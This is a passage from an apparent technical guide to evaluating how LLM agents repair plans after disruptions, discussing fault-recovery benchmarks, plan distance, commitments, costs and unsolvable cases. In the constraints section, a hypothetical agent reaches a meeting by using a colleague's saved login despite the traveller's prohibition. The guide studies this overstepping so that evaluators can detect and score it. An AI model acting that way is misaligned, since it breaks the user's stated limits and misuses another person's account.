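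The recovery rate is highest for explicit temporary faults, the one type that retrying always overcomes. A system that did the tasks perfectly, but could only retry after an error message, would recover from all of these faults and few others. It would average about 25% over the four types without ever revising a plan. A pooled recovery rate hides this, so an evaluator should report the four types separately.

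### What a warning changes

The standard ToolMaze prompt tells the model to complete every part of the task and does not mention faults. The alternative prompt warns that tools may fail or return unexpected data and tells the model to check that each reply makes sense. It adds that other combinations of tools may do the same job, and that the model should stop and report the problem if nothing works.

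With this prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate under faults rose from 21.94% to 42.00%. On hidden temporary faults, its rate rose from 5.75% to 27.75%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's from 6.75% to 43.25%. A low score without the warning is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot recover. The model may be able to check a suspicious reply but not do so unless told to. MiniMax-M2.7, however, scored 9.50% on hidden temporary faults without the warning and 9.25% with it.

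The warning does more than improve detection. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also went from 49.00% to 75.50% on explicit temporary faults, where an error message had already revealed the problem. Some of the gain probably came from the advice about other tools or from permission to stop. When a linear task has a permanent fault, the system should stop, but its instructions in the standard prompt are to leave nothing out.

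It is worth running the test both with and without a warning, because the two scores support different claims. The unwarned score is evidence about whether a system watches for trouble on its own, which matters on accounts of agency that stress independent operation. The warned score comes closer to measuring what the system can do about trouble.

### Separating detection from repair

A system has to notice a fault before it can repair the plan, so its recovery rate is roughly the product of two probabilities:

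recovery = P(notices the fault) × P(repairs the plan, given that it has noticed)

Suppose a system repairs its plan 60% of the time once it has noticed a fault. If it notices 95% of explicit faults, it recovers from 57% of them (0.95 × 0.60). If it notices 30% of hidden faults, it recovers from 18% (0.30 × 0.60), even though its ability to repair plans is the same in both conditions. A second system could also reach 18% by noticing 90% of hidden faults and repairing the plan in only 20% of those cases, but its developers would mainly need to improve repair rather than detection.

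The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate for ToolMaze. If the models detected every explicit fault, and if they repaired the hidden faults they detected as often as explicit ones, then they detected about 34% of the hidden temporary faults (27.7/81.4) and 46% of the hidden permanent ones (17.6/38.1). The second assumption is doubtful, because an error message identifies the call that failed, whereas a system that finds an absurd price in its results may be unable to trace it to the tool that produced it.

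Evaluators can avoid the assumption by having a monitor flag hidden faults. Woo and colleagues describe an experiment in which monitors attached notes to faulty replies, identifying the fault and the tools that could help. ToolMaze success across four models rose from 10.9% to 28.1%. Because the notes also listed tools, the gain combines help with detection and repair. A note that only reported the fault would separate the two better.

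Models can ignore even an explicit error. Woo and colleagues left a temporary error in the tool's reply, where agents normally receive it, and five of six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, including one that never repeated it. The researchers then added a note in a new user turn that restated the error and said what to do about it. Success on ToolMaze's explicit faults rose by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. Because the note told the models what to do, these gains are not evidence of better diagnosis. But in other comparisons, which kept the advice the same, how it was delivered still affected what the models did next. An evaluator should therefore record where the error text appears, since two laboratories could use the same fault and get different scores from the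 same model.

### What a permanent fault demands

"Permanent" covers several situations. Woo and colleagues distinguish a call that will work once the system corrects it, such as an edit with an empty field, from one the system cannot fix, such as a request for data it has no permission to read. The system should change the argument in the first case and report to the user in the second. Plan repair in the fuller sense begins when the original action is no longer possible but there is another way to reach the goal.

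Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Hell or High Water*, built a test around that case. They turned a collection of database questions into 830 problems and 4,450 functions, so that each problem has at least two solutions with no function in common. The test disables the first relevant function that the agent calls and says so plainly, with a message that the function is unavailable and that the agent should try a different one. A bare retry fails, but the problem remains solvable in no more than three steps. These are the accuracies from August 2025, all for models that are now old:

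| Model | No fault | First function disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% |

Each model lost between 36% and 45% of its original accuracy. The breakdown of errors suggests that this was due to failed searches rather than models sticking to their first plan. In 53% to 66% of the failures, the right function never appeared in the agent's search results. When the researchers removed the search tool and listed only the three relevant functions in the prompt, the fault hardly affected Qwen 2.5. The main test therefore measures the ability to search a large catalogue as well as to change course. An evaluator who wants to measure only the second should keep the list of options short.

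*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes the search problem by supplying a substitute tool. It has 4,209 cases in 22 domains. In 300 of them, an error replaces an important tool's reply, and the model has to choose its next action. The researchers count switching to the substitute as the best response, and record separately whether the model did something else with another tool, retried, or refused to act.

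Gemini 3 Pro, the newest of the 12 models, chose the substitute in 78.0% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 76.7% and GPT-5 in 76.3%. GPT-4o did so in 42.3% and used another tool in 46.3%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash retried in 24.3%. These categories are more informative than a success rate because they show what a model does instead of recovering. But the test scores only the next action, so a model gets full credit for picking the substitute even if it would then have used it wrongly, and the results do not yet show whether models can complete a repaired plan.

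### Whether recovery is a distinct capability

Zhu, Ma and colleagues make the stronger claim that recovery is a separate capability, which does not come with general improvement. Their main evidence is a comparison of six open-weight models. For each tenfold increase in parameters, success on fault-free tasks rose by 17.85 points, but the recovery rate rose by only 4.88 points.

Six models is a small sample for this purpose. They come from four developers and differ in training as well as size, so the slopes do not isolate the effect of size. Without the warning, five of the six models completed fewer than 10% of the tasks with hidden faults, so some scores are near the floor.

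Scores near the floor make improvement look smaller. Suppose one ability underlies both kinds of task, and a gain in it multiplies the odds of success by 2.72. A success rate of 50% would then rise 23 points to 73%, while a rate of 5% would rise only 8 points to 13%. One ability could thus produce two slopes that differ by a factor of three.

But that can't be the whole explanation. The same gain would raise the four average recovery rates above by about 19 points on average, nearly as much as the 23 points for a model at 50%. If a single ability explained all the results, the recovery slope should have been steeper, unless the six models happened to be unusual.

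The warning also changed how the models compared. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best fault-free score of the nine models, 77.00%, but succeeded in only 21.94% of faulty runs. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 69.75% and 31.12%. With the warning, Claude succeeded in 42.00% of faulty runs and DeepSeek in 40.81%. Most of the apparent difference in recovery therefore came from how the models behaved without the warning, which makes the unwarned scores weak evidence that completing tasks and recovering from faults are separate abilities.

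The results support the claim that success without faults is a poor predictor of success with them, but they don't establish that a single further capability explains the difference. Average recovery ranges from 17.6% to 81.4% depending on the type of fault, so "recovery" may well cover several abilities, and finding out how they are related would require testing more models.

### One disruption or several

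With several disruptions, one repair can interfere with another. If the traveller loses both the flight and the hotel next to the office, the cheapest new flight may land too late for check-in at the only hotel left. A system that repairs each booking separately could therefore produce an unworkable trip even if each repair is sound on its own.

Yuan and colleagues test this with 200 trips that lose two or three resources at once but are still solvable. In their September 2026 results, the replanner using Gemini 3.8 Flash repaired 96.0% of the solvable trips that lost one resource and 93.0% of those that lost two or three. IPyHOPPER's repair rate fell from 95.7% to 89.0%. The largest drop, from 83.7% to 67.0%, was for an agent that uses the same Gemini model to edit the accepted itinerary directly.

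The repair rate should drop as losses are added, even if the disruptions don't interact. An agent that repairs 83.7% of single losses would repair about 70% of double losses and 59% of triple losses if each repair were independent. The editing agent repaired 115 of the 150 trips with two losses, or 77%, but only 19 of the 50 with three, or 38%. The result for three losses is only weak evidence of interference, because the groups contain different itineraries and the researchers didn't match them for difficulty. To measure the effect of adding disruptions, an evaluator should run the same itinerary with the flight cancelled, with the hotel closed, and with both.

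ToolMaze's combined tasks have a similar problem. They can contain one fault per branch, and they are nearly twice as long as the single-substitution tasks, on which the models did best. The lower scores on the combined tasks could come from the extra faults, the extra length or the larger number of routes.

Disruptions can also arrive one after another. Yuan and colleagues present theirs all at once, so no system has to repair a plan it has already repaired. A sequence would provide the repeated repairs that James's comparison requires.

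### Changed world or changed goal

All the disruptions so far change what the system can do, but not what the traveller asks for. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes a wider range of changes than tool failures. Its 227 tasks contain triggers that alter prices, routes or available tools while the agent is working. These triggers fire at a set time, in a set place or after a particular action. For feasible tasks, a program checks the final state against a list of conditions.

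In May 2026 the best model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 35.39% of the tasks. DeepSeek V3.2 completed 32.16% and GPT-5.4-mini 12.92%. Even when a task counted as completed if any one of eight fresh attempts succeeded, the best model stayed below 50%. When the researchers removed the triggers and ran four models on the static versions, all four did better and their ranking changed considerably. This agrees with ToolMaze's finding that fault-free scores are a poor guide.

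Hui and colleagues compared successful and failed runs and found three recurring errors. Some agents carried on as though nothing had changed. Some noticed a problem but misread it, such as by treating a legal restriction as a technical glitch. Others made a sensible change but didn't check that it was enough. The product of detection and repair therefore leaves out at least two steps, diagnosing the problem and verifying the result. Logging all four steps would show where a system fails.

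The researchers also trained a small model, with 4 billion parameters, on examples of dynamic tasks that they had cleaned of these errors. It completed 10.57% of the tasks before training and 27.17% after, about the same as the much larger GLM-5.1. Practice with this sort of disruption evidently raises the score a good deal. A developer who reports a high score should say whether the system has had such practice, because that affects how well the result applies to unfamiliar disruptions.

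Changing the goal tests whether a system updates its plan even when no tool has failed. Suppose the flight is cancelled and the meeting then moves from 09:00 to 14:00. Revision Z, which lands at 11:00, is now feasible, and it costs 170 euros less than X while keeping as many bookings. A system that still buys X is probably still planning for the 09:00 meeting. A scorer that checks only feasibility would miss this mistake, because X remains feasible.

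On Boddy and Joseph's account, sticking to the old deadline could count as goal persistence. But in what Ferreira calls delegated agency, the traveller keeps authority over the goal, so updating it is part of the job. An evaluator should decide beforehand which behaviour to credit. Tests that change the goal seem less common than tests with broken tools, though Zhu, Ma and colleagues cite Multi-Mission Tool Bench, in which the agent's missions change.

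### Solvable or not

If every disruption has a solution, a system that never gives up has an advantage. Adding unsolvable cases corrects for this, but the test still needs solvable ones, because a system that always gave up would get a perfect score on unsolvable cases alone.

Cases can be unsolvable for different reasons, and models that recognise one kind may miss another. Sun and colleagues wrote 400 such cases, in which the requirements conflict, information is missing, a necessary tool is absent, or the model cannot see an image it needs. The models refused at these rates:

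| Model | Conflicting requirements | Missing information | Missing tool | Missing image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 40% | 75% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65% | 43% | 65% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 19% | 16% | 53% |

An evaluator who used only conflicting requirements would find the three models fairly similar. If the evaluator used only missing tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would seem unable to recognise an impossible task. Missing tools are the closest match to the disruptions in plan repair, because a disruption typically takes a resource away.

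The share of unsolvable cases also affects how agents rank. With DeepSeek V4 Flash as the model, Yuan and colleagues' replanner repaired 338 of 375 solvable trips and recognised 85 of 125 unsolvable ones. The editing agent repaired only 318 but recognised all 125 unsolvable trips, so it scored higher overall, with 443 successes to 423. At the same rates, the replanner would have scored higher if fewer than about one trip in seven had been unsolvable. Nobody knows the right proportion for travel in general, so evaluations should report the repair and recognition rates separately.

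Evaluators can also measure how long a system persists. Wang and colleagues gave agents only functions that could not solve the problem. Llama 3.3 was much more likely to give up before running out of turns, whereas Qwen 2.5 generally continued to the end. Scoring only the final answer would miss this difference, which affects how much a user pays for a hopeless search.

Stopping can also be right when a solution exists. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* presents a theory in which the value of a repair falls as the disruption becomes more extensive. If making a new plan is worth less than giving up, repair is the best choice only while the disruption is limited enough that repairing is worth more than giving up. For example, a traveller might prefer to join a meeting by video rather than pay 2,000 euros for the last seat. Counting every abandoned solvable trip as a failure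 implies that the goal is worth any price, so the test request should state a spending limit.

### When it strikes

A disruption can come before the system acts, halfway through an action, or after the action has taken effect. The timing matters most for actions that change something outside the system, such as a payment. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where the server carries out a request but the confirmation is lost. The agent sees an error and cannot tell from the message whether the request went through.

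The main experiment uses 12 workflows and two small Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Each run with a fault has a matching run without one. The agents completed 83.54% of the fault-free runs, but in those cases they correctly completed the matching run with a fault only 46.72% of the time. The simplest of the three recovery methods, which retried after any error, produced a duplicate effect in 53.33% of all its trials. On five workflows where the server had no protection against repeats, it produced one in all 400 trials.

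When the server had not yet acted, by contrast, retrying caused no duplicates among the agents that could do the task. Retrying after the same kind of error message can therefore be correct or harmful, depending on whether the server has already acted. Some servers accept an identifier that lets them recognise a repeated request, and on the three workflows where this was available, every retry that used it was safe. These successes reflect the server's design as much as the agent's judgement. In further runs, reported in October 2026, the researchers also found a gap between fault-free success and recovery in Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2.

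In the travel test, the equivalent is an airline that takes the fare but doesn't confirm the booking. An agent that books again gets the traveller to the meeting but pays for two tickets. To catch this, the scorer needs a record of every completed purchase as well as the final itinerary. The agent also needs a way to look up its bookings, since otherwise the test requires a check that the agent cannot make.

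The timing of a disruption also determines how much of the plan can still change. Yuan and colleagues disrupt trips before departure, when a system can still change every booking. If the flight is cancelled after the traveller has used the first train ticket and reached the airport, the system can no longer replace the whole itinerary and has to replan from the airport. Testing the same cancellation at different points in the trip would show whether a system takes account of what has already happened.

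### Checking that the disruption works

A disruption may leave the original plan intact. *DiMuRe* (2026) describes a robot benchmark in which a disturbance can have a verified physical effect without causing a fault in execution. Similarly, a 20-minute flight delay changes the schedule, but the traveller can still get to the meeting. Doing nothing is then the right choice, but a scorer that counts it as a successful repair credits the system with an ability it didn't need to use.

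Hui and colleagues check for this before they admit a task. One LLM agent writes a plan assuming that nothing will change. A second agent carries out that plan in the changing environment and confirms that the trigger fires on schedule and has the intended effect, and that the plan then fails. People review the tasks that pass.

This check covers the plan that the first agent wrote, but the system under test may have made a different one. For example, cancelling a flight does not disrupt a plan that uses the train. Yuan and colleagues avoid this problem by supplying the initial plan. To test whether a system can repair its own plan, an evaluator can instead let it plan first and then disrupt a resource that its plan uses, much as ToolMaze assigns the fault to the first tool called. The evaluator should then rerun each system's original plan after the disruption and count a case as a repair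 only if that plan would have failed.

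## Scoring the repaired plan

An evaluator can score a repaired plan without reading any explanation of it. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) calculate every score from the plans and actions and ignore the model's stated reasons, because a persuasive rationale need not reflect how the model reached its answer. When a test covers both the plan and the explanation, scoring the plan separately also prevents a good explanation from making the judge lenient about a bad plan.

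Scoring the repaired plan takes several measures, because a revision can get the traveller to the meeting and still break a rule, cost too much or cancel a booking that somebody else was relying on.

### Validity from the changed state

In classical planning, an action is applicable if its preconditions hold when the agent carries it out. A plan is executable if every action is applicable in turn, and valid if it also ends in a state that satisfies the goal. After a disruption, the scorer has to start this check from the changed state. If the traveller is already at the airport when the airline cancels the flight, a plan that begins with a train from home is invalid, even if it would have worked that morning.

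Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues automate the check. They give a system a task in ordinary language, such as assigning patients to hospital beds, and keep a hidden model of the task in PDDL, a standard language for describing planning problems. A program called VAL compares the system's plan with the hidden model and reports the first step that fails. In 1,800 runs, the best configuration that wrote the whole plan in advance solved 77.5% of the 40 solvable tasks, while the best agent that acted step by step solved 40.0%. The four models, from the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 families, are old and not trained for long reasoning, so these rates are a poor guide to current systems.

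The method also distinguishes plans that stop at an impossible step, which suggests that the system has lost track of the state, from plans that run but miss the goal, which suggests that it has misjudged what the goal requires. With a plain prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite wrote executable plans for 45.0% of the solvable tasks but reached the goal in only 25.0%.

Logging when the system checks the state helps to interpret these failures. The agents checked it before only 7.3% of their actions, and inapplicable actions accounted for 84% of their failures on solvable tasks. Only the agent's own actions changed the state in those tasks, so an agent could in principle have tracked it without checking, which isn't possible after an unannounced cancellation.

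Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also prove that, given enough calls, an agent acting step by step never has to do worse than the same model planning in advance, because it can fetch the task description, write a complete plan and carry it out. A similar argument applies to repair, since a system that knows what has changed can always set aside the old plan and treat the situation as a new task. This suggests giving the same model the changed situation as a fresh problem, as a control. If it does better there than it did mid-trip, the shortfall comes from how it handles the disruption rather than from the difficulty of the remaining problem.

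### Constraints and forbidden routes

Yuan and colleagues accept a repair only if the itinerary is complete, meets the traveller's requirements and budget, is consistent in time and place, and avoids resources the disruption made unavailable. A system may not relax the request to make the problem solvable.

Checks on the final itinerary can miss a forbidden step the agent took to arrange it. Suppose the traveller has told the agent not to use anyone else's accounts. The only suitable flight has no seats on general sale, but the agent finds a colleague's saved login for a frequent-flyer scheme and uses it to book a seat reserved for members. The traveller reaches the meeting, and the itinerary passes every check.

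The evaluator should score this run as a failure, because the rule was part of the task. The run is still evidence of goal persistence in Boddy and Joseph's sense, since the agent met an obstacle and changed its approach. Recording persistence and the violation separately, as in this scheme, preserves both facts:

| What the system does | Task | Persistence | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a permitted revision after several attempts | Success | Shown | None |
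| Reaches the meeting by a forbidden route | Failure | Shown | Recorded, with its severity |
| Gives up although a permitted revision exists | Failure | Not shown | None |
| Reports correctly that only forbidden routes remain | Success | Not scored | None |

A buyer most needs to know that the second system is capable but ignores its limits, and averaging the columns would hide this behind a middling score.

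Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues use a stricter rule that ends the run at the first inapplicable action, on the grounds that such an action would be unsafe, illegal or physically impossible in a real deployment. A badly formed call, such as one that names a tool that doesn't exist, only returns an error. An agent therefore gains nothing from a forbidden shortcut, provided that the hidden model includes the prohibition as a precondition. But the rule treats forbidden and impossible actions alike. An agent that tries to board a cancelled flight is mistaken about the world, whereas one that uses a colleague's login may understand the situation and ignore the prohibition.

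The simulated booking tool should accept the forbidden purchase and log it. If the tool blocks the purchase at login, a scorer that reads only completed bookings will miss the attempted violation. The most informative test case makes the forbidden purchase the only way to complete the plan, because an agent that persists will then act differently from one that respects the rule. Evaluators should fix the scoring rule before they see any runs, because how they score cheating can change the result, as it does for estimates of how long a task an AI system can complete.

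### Quality

Valid plans can differ in quality. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues score quality by dividing the length of the shortest valid plan by the length of the plan the system chose, so a plan twice as long as necessary scores 0.5. The successful plans in their study averaged 0.95.

An evaluator has to compare a repaired plan with the best plan available after the disruption, because comparing it with the original would penalise the system for the airline's cancellation. If Y is the cheapest revision that gets the traveller to the meeting on time, the avoidable extra cost of X is 160 euros, not the full 180. Length is a poor measure of a trip, so the evaluator should state in the request how much price and arrival time matter.

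Another possible standard is a plan written by a person. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, tested it in March 2026 on 104 tasks on live websites. GPT-5 nano divided each task into subgoals, either in natural language or in PDDL, and then tried to achieve them by clicking, typing and searching. If a subgoal kept failing, the model had one chance to revise the plan, either by continuing from the last successful step or by starting again. An LLM judge compared the plans with subgoals based on experts' annotations. These are the shares of human steps that matched exactly one step in the model's plan:

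| Form of plan | Before replanning | After replanning |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language | 60.6% | 56.1% |
| PDDL | 67.7% | 59.0% |

After replanning, the agents' plans matched the human plans less closely, but the agents completed more of their subgoals and succeeded in more tasks. Aghzal and colleagues infer that a model writes more workable plans after exploring the site. Scoring plans by their resemblance to the human ones would have given the replanned versions lower marks.

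The fall in agreement may be partly an artefact. When the model chose to continue its old plan, its instructions were to list only the remaining steps. A step it had already completed could therefore count as missing from the new plan, and the share of missing steps in PDDL plans rose from 2.2% to 14.5%.

The gain in performance is uncertain too. Subgoal completion measures a plan against its own subgoals, so it rises if the new subgoals are easier. An LLM judged completion, and it agreed with manual checks in 41 of 50 cases. Some of the gain may also come from having another attempt. The study is a good reason not to judge a plan's quality by its similarity to a human plan, but it doesn't establish how much replanning helps.

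### Plan distance

Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, argued that a new plan should stay close to the old one. Plan distance, used earlier to compare X and Y, is their measure. If P is the old plan and P′ the new one, the distance is

d(P, P′) = |P \ P′| + |P′ \ P|

where the first term counts the actions dropped and the second the actions added. That gives 1 + 1 = 2 for X and 6 + 6 = 12 for Y.

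The distance is lower for a plan that replaces fewer of the actions it drops. If Y dropped the same six bookings but replaced only four, its distance would fall to 10, although the traveller would have lost just as much of the old plan and gained less. Counting only the dropped actions avoids this problem and gives 1 for X and 6 for Y. Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati (2014), in *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning*, match the two counts to different purposes. Someone who has to explain the new plan to a supervisor must account for both added and dropped actions, but other people who relied on the old plan may only need to know which actions were dropped.

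Yuan and colleagues count a replacement as one edit, whereas the older research counts it as two. They also report the share of the old itinerary that survives, treating a day's attractions as a single item. Changing one of three attractions counts as one edit and changing all three counts as three, but in both cases all of that day's attractions count as lost.

Distance means little for a failed repair, because a system that does nothing has a distance of zero. Yuan and colleagues therefore average it over successful repairs only. But each method succeeds on different trips, so one that repairs only the easy ones can look stable. Comparing methods on the trips that both repaired reduces this problem. On 167 trips that had lost two or three resources, Yuan and colleagues' replanner changed 9.1 items on average and kept 57% of the itinerary, while IPyHOPPER changed 2.2 and kept 87%.

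Some disruptions also require more changes than others. If the closest feasible revision changes four bookings, a system that changes five has made one unnecessary change. An evaluator who can compute this minimum should subtract it from the number of changes the system made. The best result among the three methods in the travel comparison is not a safe substitute, because none of them is guaranteed to find the minimum and even the best result may exceed it.

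### Whether repair is easier than replanning

Repairing a plan is not always easier than making a new one, even though most of the plan already exists. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, an unreviewed preprint by Gaurav Tewari dated November 2026, summarises a 1995 proof by Nebel and Koehler that reusing a plan is no easier in the worst case than planning from scratch, and that keeping as much of the old plan as possible can be strictly harder. It can be harder because finding the closest workable plan means solving the new problem and also ruling out every plan that is closer to the old one.

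In experiments by Fox and colleagues, however, repair preserved more of the original plan than replanning did, and could produce the new plan more efficiently. They built their repair method on an existing planner called LPG. In one domain, according to Tewari, repair changed 8.9% of the original plan's first-step actions and replanning changed 66.0%.

The two results are compatible because a worst-case proof concerns the hardest problems, while the experiments used particular benchmark problems. An evaluator therefore shouldn't treat a small plan distance as a sign that the system saved effort.

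### Commitments kept

A repaired plan can stay close to the old one and still fail the people relying on it. Talamadupula and colleagues separate three aims that researchers had tended to treat as interchangeable: finding any new plan quickly, keeping the new plan similar to the old one, and respecting commitments. They model a commitment as a condition that the new plan should still bring about, with a penalty if it doesn't. Commitments can arise because others have built their plans around the old one, because cost or time is limited, or because the agent has already paid to set something up.

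To compare the aims, the researchers simulated a warehouse in which forklifts and other vehicles carry packages to be packed. Packages fell off at random and vehicles broke down. They generated 48 problems with 1 to 12 packages and ran the same planner with each aim. Planning from scratch was faster by orders of magnitude. Aiming for similarity produced plans closest to the old ones, but generally broke the most commitments, even more than planning from scratch.

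Talamadupula and colleagues suggest two reasons. The few actions the planner changed may have been the ones other agents relied on, and some of the actions it kept may no longer have had the promised effect once the state had changed. The experiment used one planner, one invented domain and the same penalty for every broken commitment, so the ranking might differ under other conditions. It still shows that a repaired plan's similarity to the original can be a poor measure of how well it keeps commitments.

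The same conflict can arise in the itinerary. Suppose the traveller has promised to send a colleague a document by midnight on Sunday. X keeps nine bookings but breaks the promise because it doesn't land until Monday. Y replaces six bookings and lands in time. X scores better on plan distance, 2 against 12, even though the colleague would much prefer Y.

An evaluator can score the repaired plan by listing the commitments that existed before the disruption, weighting each one, and checking which ones the new plan fulfils. The system must be able to learn about these commitments from the request or the tools. On Bratman's account, the evaluator must also distinguish promises to other people from the traveller's own settled intentions, because a system that protects only the promises may be following instructions about other people rather than treating its plan as settled.

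### What a change costs

Tewari builds the stability price, the penalty for each unit of plan distance, into a model of the choice between repairing and replanning. In the model, n is the number of actions left, d is the share of them that the disruption affects, V is the value of completing the best new plan and σ is the stability price. The two responses are worth

new plan = V − c_P − σ δ_P n

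repair = V − Δ(d) − c_R(d) − σ δ_R(d) n

Here c_P and c_R(d) are the effort needed to work out the new plan and the repair. Δ(d) is the quality lost by staying near the old plan, and δ_P and δ_R(d) are the plan distances per remaining action.

The preprint's baseline has n = 30, V = 40, c_P = 3 and δ_P = 0.8, with c_R(d) = 6d^1.2, Δ(d) = 8d^1.5 and δ_R(d) = 0.25d. If the disruption affects half the plan, d is 0.5. Working out the repair then costs about 2.6, the loss of quality is about 2.8, and the plan distance is 3.75. A new plan costs 3 to work out and has a distance of 24. The better response depends on the price of change:

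| Price per unit of distance | New plan | Repair | Better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.0 | 34.6 | New plan |
| 0.12 | 34.1 | 34.1 | About equal |
| 0.25 | 31.0 | 33.6 | Repair |

A test that rewards repair must therefore specify the downsides of changing the plan. If there are none, a system that discards the old plan here is making the better choice, and marking it down penalises good judgement.

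The penalty for changing the plan also affects how much of it can be disrupted before replanning becomes better than repair. With the same baseline, repair is better until the disruption affects about 32% of the plan when changes carry no penalty, and about 65% when the penalty is 0.25. Above a penalty of about 0.67, repair is better however large the disruption, so a program that always repaired would make the right choice every time. To test judgement, an evaluator needs some cases where repair is better and some where replanning is.

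The evaluator can turn the travel example into a matched pair by giving the same trip twice and changing only σ, the inconvenience of each booking dropped or added. The evaluator sets σ at 10 euros in the first request and 20 in the second, and says in both that any arrival before 09:00 is equally good. Apart from arrival time, X costs 180 + 2σ euros and Y costs 20 + 12σ. X therefore costs 200 euros and Y 140 in the first request, while X costs 220 and Y 260 in the second. A system that chooses Y in the first and X in the second is responding to σ, whereas one that chooses X both times may simply have a habit of making small repairs.

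The number of cancelled bookings doesn't determine d, because damage can spread through a plan. If each of ten steps depends on the one before, a failure at a random step affects 5.5 steps on average, including the failed step, compared with one if the steps are independent. Tewari treats these figures as upper bounds when the system can find a substitute with the same effect. In X, for example, replacing the flight leaves the other nine bookings intact.

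The model's algebra is easy to check, but its inputs were chosen rather than measured. The preprint's numerical tests confirm that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but they involve no deployed agents. Tewari works at an investment firm that specialises in AI and discloses a possible personal stake in investments that the preprint's themes could affect. The warehouse results suggest that the single price is also a simplification, because changing a booking that a colleague depends on may be far more disruptive than changing one that nobody else has noticed.

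### The cost of recovery

The evaluator should also record the time, model calls and money that a system spends on finding the new plan. ToolMaze's recovery cost, for example, penalises unnecessary tool calls. In their September 2026 travel comparison, Yuan and colleagues counted tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. These are the results for IPyHOPPER and for the two methods that used Gemini 3.8 Flash, on the 500 trips with one disruption and the 200 with two or three:

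| | Replanner | IPyHOPPER | Editing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, one disruption | 97.0% | 96.8% | 87.8% |
| Success, two or three | 93.0% | 89.0% | 67.0% |
| Itinerary kept, one disruption | 65% | 93% | 93% |
| Itinerary kept, two or three | 57% | 87% | 86% |
| Tokens per trip, one disruption | 1,369 | 0 | 23,469 |
| Tokens per trip, two or three | 1,594 | 0 | 67,631 |

The editing agent made about one change in each successful single-disruption repair but used 17 times as many tokens as the replanner. A small change to the plan can therefore take many tokens to find. IPyHOPPER uses no language model but still needs computing time. On trips with several disruptions, its median time was 2.3 seconds but its mean was 20.2, because 12 of the 200 runs hit the 300-second limit. Reporting only the median would leave out the effect of those runs.

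Token counts can also leave out failed attempts. The researchers reran 283 single-disruption cases for the editing agent with DeepSeek after errors caused by their account balance with the model provider. They also reran 43 compound cases with Gemini after execution errors. They kept the final outputs and excluded the discarded attempts from the token counts. This is reasonable when comparing methods, but a user would have to pay for any retries that the provider charged for.

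The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repairing rather than replanning, because the methods differ in the feedback they receive, the alternatives they consider and their computing budgets. The replanner's solver also isn't instructed to stay close to the accepted itinerary, so the 65% it preserved doesn't show how much it could preserve if changes were penalized.

### Recognising that no plan exists

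A scorer needs to measure both how often the system recognises unsolvable cases and how often it wrongly declares a solvable case impossible. In the experiments by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, the older models made only one false declaration in 1,440 runs on solvable tasks, but this was because they rarely declared any task impossible. They recognised unsolvable tasks in only 32 of 360 runs.

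Systems that planned in advance correctly declared a task unsolvable 22 times, but 13 of those declarations came from a single task, in which a robot had no gripper able to pick anything up. All 125 unsolvable trips used by Yuan and colleagues involve a conflict over a required hotel. IPyHOPPER recognised every one, while the editing agent with Qwen 3.8 Flash recognised 48%. These rates might not carry over to trips that are unsolvable for a different reason, such as no flight landing in time.

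Whether a case is unsolvable can also depend on what counts as a repair. In *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared*, Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues (2025) proved that three programs that divide tasks into subtasks solve different versions of the repair problem. One, which they call REWRITE, requires the steps already taken and those still to come to form a single plan that its rules would have allowed from the start. The other two, IPyHOPPER and SHOPFIXER, can abandon a half-finished task and try it again in another way.

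Suppose the traveller has taken a train to the airport when the airline cancels the flight, but could still reach the meeting by coach. If the planning rules include "train to the airport, then fly" and "coach all the way", but no plan for taking a coach from the airport, REWRITE would find no repair. The other two could treat the train journey as already completed and start the coach plan from the airport. A traveller would accept that solution, so a scorer that followed REWRITE's definition would wrongly mark it as a failure.

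IPyHOPPER checks only whether the individual actions in the remaining plan will work, whereas SHOPFIXER also checks the conditions attached to the larger tasks those actions belong to. If an employer allows coach travel only with a manager's approval, and the rules require that approval for the coach journey as a whole rather than for buying the ticket, IPyHOPPER could keep a coach booking after the manager withdraws approval. Zaidins and colleagues prove that every SHOPFIXER solution is also available to IPyHOPPER, but not the reverse. Before calling a trip unsolvable, the evaluator therefore has to specify which conditions the revised plan must still satisfy and whether it may abandon a task the traveller has already begun.

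## Asking for and scoring the explanation of trade-offs

Before asking a system to explain its repaired plan, an evaluator needs to know what a correct answer would contain. That depends on the task, because some disruptions leave several sensible plans and others leave only one.

### When a task contains a trade-off

Write f_i(p) for how well plan p does on objective i, such as price or arrival time, with higher values better. One feasible plan dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A feasible plan is Pareto-optimal if no other feasible plan dominates it. Plans p and q present a trade-off if both are Pareto-optimal and each beats the other somewhere:

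f_i(p) > f_i(q) for some i, and f_j(q) > f_j(p) for some j

X and Y fit this definition because X keeps more bookings, while Y is cheaper and arrives earlier. Z is infeasible, so it isn't part of the comparison.

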